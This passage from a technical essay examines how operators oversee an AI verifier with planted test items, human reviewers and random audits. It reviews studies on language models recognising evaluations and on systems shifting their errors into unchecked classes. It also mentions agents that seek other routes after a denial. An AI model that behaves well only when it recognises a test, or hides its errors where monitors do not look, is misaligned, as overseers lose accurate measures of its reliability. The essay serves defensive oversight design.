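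| Changes that are expensive to reverse | 200 | One person reviews each item for three minutes | 10 |
| Changes that are easy to reverse | 700 | Wait for the repaired verifier | 0 |

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of bad items would together catch 84% if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice they will catch fewer, because an error that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the other too.

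Waiting only delays the 700 easily reversible items, and the repaired verifier can clear them quickly. If some are urgent, the operator can let the degraded verifier's approvals take effect and mark those items for the look-back. With 1% of items bad and an 80% catch rate, the degraded verifier would let through about 1.4 bad items a day if it handled all 700. That may be acceptable after a gradual decline, but not after a missed tripwire item or a suspected compromise.

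Like a partial suspension, the sorting has to rely on facts that are visible before the review. It also has to settle most cases, because a fallback plan that sends every kind of work to a person doesn't reduce anyone's workload. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions that the rules had referred to them.

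How well a system selects items for review can matter as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 items a day, the difference would be 96 items, or nearly five hours of review.

The operator can also slow down the evaluated system. If its agents produce only 600 items a day, four reviewers can keep up for as long as the repair takes. Pausing the least important agents is usually better than letting them fill the review queue, because work goes stale while it waits. A code change that waits a week may no longer fit the files around it. Agents also tend to look for another route after a denial, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, so each rejection may produce another item to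 review. The operator should therefore limit total requests as well as tasks.

### Testing the human fallback

An operator can also use planted items to test the people who replace the verifier. Reid and colleagues recommend putting known-bad outputs, artificial failures and replays of past near misses into the approval stream and recording how many the reviewers catch. When a historical case has no agreed verdict, they suggest having people first settle on one with ample time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers decide under their normal load.

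It is best to test people and the verifier on the same items, because a verifier that catches 80% of subtle errors may be better than a person who catches 90% of obvious ones. The test should also include known-good items, since reviewers who know the verifier has just failed may start to reject anything unfamiliar. The software that stops planted items from taking effect has to stay on after the circuit breaker trips, because people will approve some of the known-bad items.

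Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can properly check, and warn that it can set in well before any visible failure. They recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The operator should track:

- how long items wait in the queue
- how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour
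- how much time a reviewer spends on each item
- how often reviewers escalate or override a decision
- what share of planted errors they catch

When the load exceeds the limit, the system should delay work, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Reid and colleagues do not set a universal limit, so the operator has to find one by experiment. Suppose reviewers catch 85 of 100 planted items when they handle 60 items a day, but only 65 of 100 when they handle 150. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the limit should be well below 150.

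Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults, so they missed defects that produced no visible error, yet they felt confident. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, including the one in which they let the most overreach through.

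Reviewers also need the power to act on the problems they spot. Reid and colleagues want them to have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back what it has done. Reviewers who can only approve or reject single requests may block one bad action without stopping the agent from attempting the next.

A trip doesn't last long enough for the operator to measure how good the reviewers are. If the operator plants 12 known-bad items on the first day and the reviewers catch nine, the Wilson interval for their catch rate runs from 47% to 91%. The reviewers could be much worse than the degraded verifier or clearly better. The operator therefore needs to measure their catch rate before the breaker trips.

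### Keeping reviewers in practice

A reliable verifier leaves people with little to review, so they may be out of practice when it fails. Reid and colleagues warn that overseers may gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need to judge a system's output, and recommend reserving a proportion of decisions for people.

Peer review offers some indirect evidence on how long such skills last. In the BMJ trial, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than the control group soon after training, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary published by ASAPbio. Cochrane reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. These results suggest that an operator can't train its reviewers once and expect them to be ready a year later, though forgetting a short course is different from losing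 expertise built up over years.

Regular human review can take little time. If a team of four reviews a random 5% of the 1,000 daily decisions, the work takes two and a half hours a day in total, or less than 40 minutes per person. The operator can also add five known-bad items a day, or 100 over four working weeks. If the team catches 70 of them, its catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. The operator then knows before a handover that the team is weaker than a verifier that catches 80%, and can plan to keep the verifier's rejections in force and hold the most dangerous work.

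The reviewers' verdicts on the real items also supply fresh labels, like those Netflix collects each week.

Reviewers will probably perform better in this routine practice than they would after a trip. About one item in ten is bad in the practice stream, against one in a hundred in the real one, and people find more targets when targets are common. Each reviewer also has only a dozen or so items to review. An occasional drill gives a more realistic catch rate. For one day, the operator suspends automatic approval, sends reviewers the full load and plants only a few known-bad items. One drill contains too few planted items to give a precise catch rate, so the operator has to combine the results of several. But a single drill is enough to show how many items the team can get through in a day and whether reviewers have the access they need.

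## When planted items are recognised

The calculations so far assume that neither the verifier nor the evaluated system can tell planted items from real ones. If either can, the score on planted items may stay high while bad work gets through. A verifier that recognises a test may judge it more carefully than real work. An evaluated system may learn which kinds of work the operator tests and make its errors elsewhere. The score would then overstate how much bad work the verifier catches, even if the verifier treats every item alike.

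### A verifier that is careful only on tests

Let *q* be the share of known-bad planted items that the verifier recognises. If it judges the others as it judges real work, then

observed catch rate = *q* × (catch rate on recognised items) + (1 − *q*) × (catch rate on real items).

Suppose a verifier catches 95% of the planted items it recognises but only 60% of real bad items. If it recognises half of the planted items, the operator measures a catch rate of 77.5%. If it recognises all of them, the operator measures 95%, which is the normal rate in the running example, so the breaker stays closed while the verifier misses 40% of real bad items.

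The table shows how recognition delays a trip. It assumes 20 planted items and 10 real bad ones a day, and a CUSUM threshold of ln 1,000.

| Planted items recognised | Measured catch rate | Average time to trip | Real bad items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 16 items (less than a day) | 3 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 37 items (2 days) | 7 |
| 80% | 88% | 170 items (8.5 days) | 34 |
| 90% | 91.5% | 750 items (5 weeks) | 150 |
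| All | 95% | 18,000 items (2.5 years) | 3,600 |

In the last row, the breaker trips only by chance, as rarely as it would for a healthy verifier.

Recognition also hides declines in performance on real work. If the verifier recognises half of the planted items and keeps judging those just as well, a 20-point fall in its catch rate on real work lowers the measured rate by only ten points. A rise in recognition can also look like an improvement. If *q* goes from 10% to 50% in the example, the measured rate rises from 63.5% to 77.5%, even though the catch rate on real work has not changed.

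An operator who knows *q* can work out how misleading the score could be. In the worst case, the verifier catches every item it recognises, so its catch rate on real items is at least

(observed rate − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

Occasional recognition does little harm, because with a measured rate of 95% this minimum is still 94.7% if the verifier recognises 6% of the planted items. It falls to 90% if the verifier recognises half of them, and to 50% if it recognises nine in ten.

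A verifier may check text more thoroughly because it resembles an exam question, even if the verifier is not trying to pass a test. Planted items can also be easier or harder than real ones even when the verifier does not recognise them, which is the non-commutability problem described earlier.

### An evaluated system that errs elsewhere

Now suppose the verifier treats planted and real items alike. It catches 95% of errors in the classes that the operator tests with planted items and 60% in all others. Of the ten bad items a day, nine belong to tested classes, so the verifier misses fewer than one a day. The team then retrains the evaluated system on the verifier's verdicts, and errors in the tested classes become rare. If there are still ten bad items a day but all belong to untested classes, the verifier misses four a day. The catch rate on planted items is still 95%, because they cover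 only the tested classes.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. Wahi points out that an optimiser can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing it, simply by keeping the outputs that score highest. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a flaw that the verifier scores as a strength. Even without any learning, a system that writes 100 drafts and submits the one the verifier rates highest will submit a flawed draft 63% of the time.

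More realistic planted items help with a verifier that is careful only on tests, but not with an evaluated system that errs elsewhere. For that, the operator needs planted items in more classes, or checks on real work. (Rules fitted to the planted items, discussed earlier, cause a similar gap from the verifier's side.)

### How often people notice

Airport screeners sometimes recognise projected threats because the images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projections from the machines at a European airport, with at least 12 rating each image. By their average ratings, 24% of the images contained artifacts, meaning visible flaws in how the software had added the threat, and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a threat where no attacker would put it. At least one of these faults appeared in 34% of the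 images. That share ranged from 8% in one type of image to 65% in another, so an airport could make its tests much more convincing by choosing images carefully.

These figures come from screeners who were looking for flaws and could ask the software to outline the threat, so they are not recognition rates. At work, screeners may notice that an image is odd only after they have found the threat. Even in the worst case, recognition would have had a fairly small effect on the measured detection rate. Screeners at this airport detected 88% of projections on average. If they had recognised all of the faulty 34% and never missed one, they would still have detected about 82% of the convincing images. The experiment by Riz à Porta and colleagues, described earlier, found that artifacts had only a small effect on detection, so the true rate for convincing images is probably closer to 88%.

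Forensic analysts recognised even fewer tests. Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the Houston Forensic Science Center submitted 973 blind samples, or mock cases, to its own analysts between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 of those (about 6%) as tests. That count may leave out tests that analysts suspected but didn't report. But even if they had recognised three times as many, a measured catch rate of 95% would imply a catch rate of at least 94% on the tests they didn't recognise.

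To keep the figure low, the centre's quality division studied how each section receives evidence before it designed the samples. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, case managers stand between the people who request tests and the analysts who perform them, and blind testing would be impossible without this separation.

Forensic laboratories also have an advantage over most operators because they can make test material that is almost the same as real samples. A technician can add a precise amount of alcohol to blood, but there is no way to measure out the errors in a contract so precisely. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 blind cases, of which 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained one of five concentrations. The lowest was 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for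 most drivers in Texas.

### Whether language models can tell

Recent models distinguish tests from real use well above chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a random evaluation was rated as more test-like than a random real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. The task resembles a verifier's, since the model judges a finished transcript. But models would probably recognise fewer tests if they weren't asked directly, and the method assumes that they answer honestly.

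This awareness can grow without anyone training for it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like an alignment test, which checks for behaviour such as deception. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's research blog, traces this to a part of o3's training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. During that part, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote this rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

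A model's unprompted remarks are an unreliable guide to what it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An operator who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that recognition had fallen by nearly four-fifths.

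*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open models. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations could partly separate test prompts from real ones. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the classifier's scores poorly predicted which outputs did.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without otherwise mentioning tests. The sign appeared for 99.7% of the questions from one multiple-choice exam, 5.0% of one set of harmful requests and 14.8% of real users' conversations. Recognition can therefore vary greatly between classes of item, and an operator should measure it separately for each. Three families of methods for reading a model's internal state could not reliably predict when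 the sign would appear. Because the model was trained to behave this way, the percentages may not hold for other models.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, which seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

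It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour. In the research that Donnelly and colleagues review, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often some models took covert actions, but had little or no effect on the answers of several open models. These studies looked at models being tested and did not measure whether a model acting as a verifier catches more errors on items it recognises, so operators need to test this on their own verifiers.

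### Replaying real traffic

Reusing real work can make planted items realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT conversations. They kept the beginning of each conversation and had a model regenerate the next reply. A separate detector then labelled each conversation as a test or real use.

| Source | Labelled as a test |
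|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Six groups of ordinary evaluations | 98.9–100% |

The first row matters too, because a verifier that mistakes some real work for tests will judge that work carefully as well. Suppose it takes a share *q* of planted bad items and a share *s* of real bad items for tests. The measured catch rate is then too high by

(*q* − *s*) × (catch rate on apparent tests − catch rate on everything else).

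If a verifier caught 95% of the errors in items it took for tests and 60% of the errors in all others, and identified items as tests as often as this detector did, ordinary evaluations would overstate its catch rate by about 33 percentage points. An estimate from replayed conversations would be almost exactly right.

Replaying the work of a coding agent is harder, because its actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, then asked a third model to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. At first, the third model mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, that figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50%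 expected from guessing.

Differences in the surrounding software can still make the result inaccurate. In the ChatGPT study, the largest forecasting error was for a misbehaviour that was 21 times as common as predicted, apparently mainly because the replay software did not match the live system.

An operator who replays real work to a verifier needs an expert verdict on each item, and few of the items will be bad. Adding errors to real documents produces more bad items, but the errors are artificial. Replay also raises privacy questions, since real work may contain personal data.

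Some planted items will look like tests no matter how carefully they are made. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it examines arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

### Rotation and secrecy

Replacing planted items regularly prevents a verifier from recognising them from memory, but it requires a larger stock. An operator who plants 20 items a day needs 7,300 a year when using each one once, or 1,460 when using each one five times.

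Replacing planted items does not help if the new ones share the style of the old ones. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the conversation appeared. If one model writes all the planted items and another does the real work, the verifier may learn to tell the two styles apart. It is safer to have the same model produce both, or to use several sources.

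The anchor set does not rotate, so the verifier is more likely to memorise it than any other part of the stock. The operator can check for this by writing new items of the same kinds and comparing the verifier's results on the two sets. If the verifier catches 95% of the bad anchors but only 80% of equally difficult new items, it may have memorised the anchors.

Keeping the ledger secret prevents anyone from looking up which items are planted. In Houston, a separate division creates the samples, so the analysts have no access to the expected answers. The existence of the tests can be public. Airport screeners know that the software projects threats onto some bags, but not which ones. A verifier can still recognise planted items that look artificial, even if the ledger stays secret. Access logs would not reveal this, because they only record who has opened the ledger.

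### Measuring recognition with a separate model

An operator can estimate how recognisable the planted items are by asking a separate model to pick them out. The test should have the model distinguish planted bad items from real bad ones, and planted good items from real good ones. Otherwise the model could succeed by telling bad work from good.

If half of the items in the test are planted and the detector is right on a share *A* of them, then

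*q* − *s* = 2*A* − 1.

A detector that guesses is right half the time and labels planted and real items as tests at the same rate. At 60% accuracy, the two rates differ by 20 percentage points. A verifier might catch 95% of errors in items it takes for tests and 60% of errors in others. If it recognised planted items as well as the detector did, its measured catch rate would be seven percentage points too high. With 1,000 items in the detector's test, chance alone could shift that seven-point estimate by about two points either way.

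A poor result for the detector is only weak reassurance, because the verifier may be better at recognising planted items. The wording of the question also matters. Li and colleagues found that a model could score up to eight points lower with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen for that model. It is best to try several detectors, including a fresh copy of the verifier's own model. Even then, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, a model's answer to a separate question does not show whether it noticed the test during the original task.

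Counting spontaneous remarks about tests takes fewer resources. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam makes such remarks in safety evaluations and in live traffic. The rates were similar except in one evaluation. The report warns that the absence of remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

The operator can also test whether recognisable items produce different results, since recognition affects the score only if they do. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice and measured how far their behaviour shifted. Two model judges rated how much the questions looked like tests, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Across 30 questions about self-interest, the more test-like ones showed neither more nor less drift. This is mildly reassuring,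 but nearly all the questions looked like tests, so there were few that didn't to compare them with, and Kaplan does not rule out an effect.

The equivalent check for a verifier compares its catch rate on planted items that the detector classifies as obviously planted with its rate on those classified as convincing. A higher rate on the obvious items could mean that the verifier is more careful when it recognises a test, or that those items contain easier errors. Putting the same error into both an obvious and a convincing document distinguishes between these explanations.

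### Where indistinguishability can be proved

In some kinds of computing, an operator can prove that nobody can pick out the planted items in advance. In 2001, Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov studied projects that divide a huge calculation among volunteers' computers, where a volunteer might claim credit for skipped work. Suppose each computer has to apply a function *f* to a million inputs. The supervisor secretly picks ten of these inputs, calculates *f* for each, and sends the ten results, called ringers, along with the job. The volunteer must report which inputs produced them.

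The method requires a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so the only practical way to find the ten inputs is to work through the whole list. A volunteer who does a share *x* of the work finds all *n* ringers with probability *xⁿ*. Someone who does half the work has about one chance in 1,000 of finding all ten. Someone who does 90% has a 35% chance, which falls to 0.5% with 50 ringers. To keep volunteers from stopping once they have found every ringer, the supervisor also sends some false results that match none of their inputs.

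A volunteer recognises a ringer only after their computer has done the work on that input. The method cannot stop a volunteer from doing all the work and hiding a valuable result.

Quantum computing has a similar technique that does not depend on a function being hard to reverse. Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi proposed it in 2012 for a client who can prepare single qubits, the basic units of quantum information, but needs a more powerful machine to compute with them. The client sends the machine qubits in secretly chosen states, including some traps whose correct measurement results the client already knows. To anyone who doesn't know these states, every qubit looks completely random, so the machine's operator cannot find the traps with any amount of computing power.

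If the machine tampered with only one qubit in a thousand, it would probably miss a single trap. The protocol therefore encodes the calculation so that a few errors do not change the answer. To change the answer, the machine must disturb many qubits, which are likely to include at least one trap.

Both proofs work because planted and real items look exactly the same to the party being tested until it has done the work. No method of recognition can then flag planted items more often than real ones, so *q* equals *s*.

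With open-ended text, an operator cannot generate planted items from the same source as real ones or calculate how much the two differ, because there is no formula for the code changes or invoices that a company will receive next week. Experiments can show only that certain detectors failed to tell them apart. The correct verdict is also harder to establish. Golle and Mironov's supervisor finds the right result for a ringer by calculating *f*, just as for any other input, but someone who writes a known-bad contract has to choose what is wrong with it, and may choose errors unlike those that arise in real contracts.

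### Auditing real items after the verdict

The main alternative is for experts to audit real items that the operator draws at random after the verifier has given its verdicts. The verifier cannot recognise these items when it judges them, because nobody has chosen them yet. The audit also covers classes of work where the operator never planted items, so it can reveal errors that have moved to those classes.

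The drawback is that an expert has to read many approvals to find an error when bad items are rare. In the running example, a healthy verifier approves about 986 of 1,000 items a day, including one bad item every two days, so the expert would have to read about 2,000 approvals to find one missed error. If the verifier's catch rate falls to 60%, four bad items get through each day, and the expert finds one in about 250 approvals.

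To tell these two verifiers apart, the experts could read 2,000 approvals and raise an alarm if they find at least four missed errors. This would detect the degraded verifier 96% of the time and raise a false alarm for the healthy one 2% of the time. At five minutes an item, it takes 167 hours. A CUSUM would need an average of 16 planted items to detect the same decline, provided that the verifier did not recognise them. The audit grows in proportion as bad items become rarer:

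| Share of items that are bad | Approvals to read | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 16 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 1,670 |

These figures assume experts are always right. If they wrongly reject even 0.5% of good items, they will report about ten false errors in 2,000 approvals, compared with one real error from a healthy verifier. A second expert therefore has to check every item the first one rejects.

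A small audit that finds no missed errors is also weak evidence that the verifier is working. By the rule of three, if 1,000 audited approvals contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% of approvals, or about three a day. A verifier that catches 9.5 bad items a day, as a healthy one does, could therefore have a catch rate as low as 76%.

At 20 items a day, an audit of 2,000 approvals takes 100 days, during which the degraded verifier would let through 400 bad items. Random audits are too slow to trip the breaker on their own, but they can show whether the score on planted items is reliable. If the verifier scores 95% on planted items but the audit suggests 60%, the operator should check whether the verifier is recognising the planted items, or making errors in classes that have none.

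Experts can find errors faster by checking risky work more often. If half of the missed errors are in the 10% of approvals that involve payments, an expert who reads only payments will find errors five times as fast. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator then has to weight each error by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an error from a class sampled at 1% counts ten times as much as one from a class sampled at 10%. Every class must keep some chance of selection, or the evaluated system could learn to err in the class that nobody checks. Even so, with 20 random audits a day, a single bad approval has only about a 2% chance of selection, so the audits give little protection against an attacker who needs just one bad approval.
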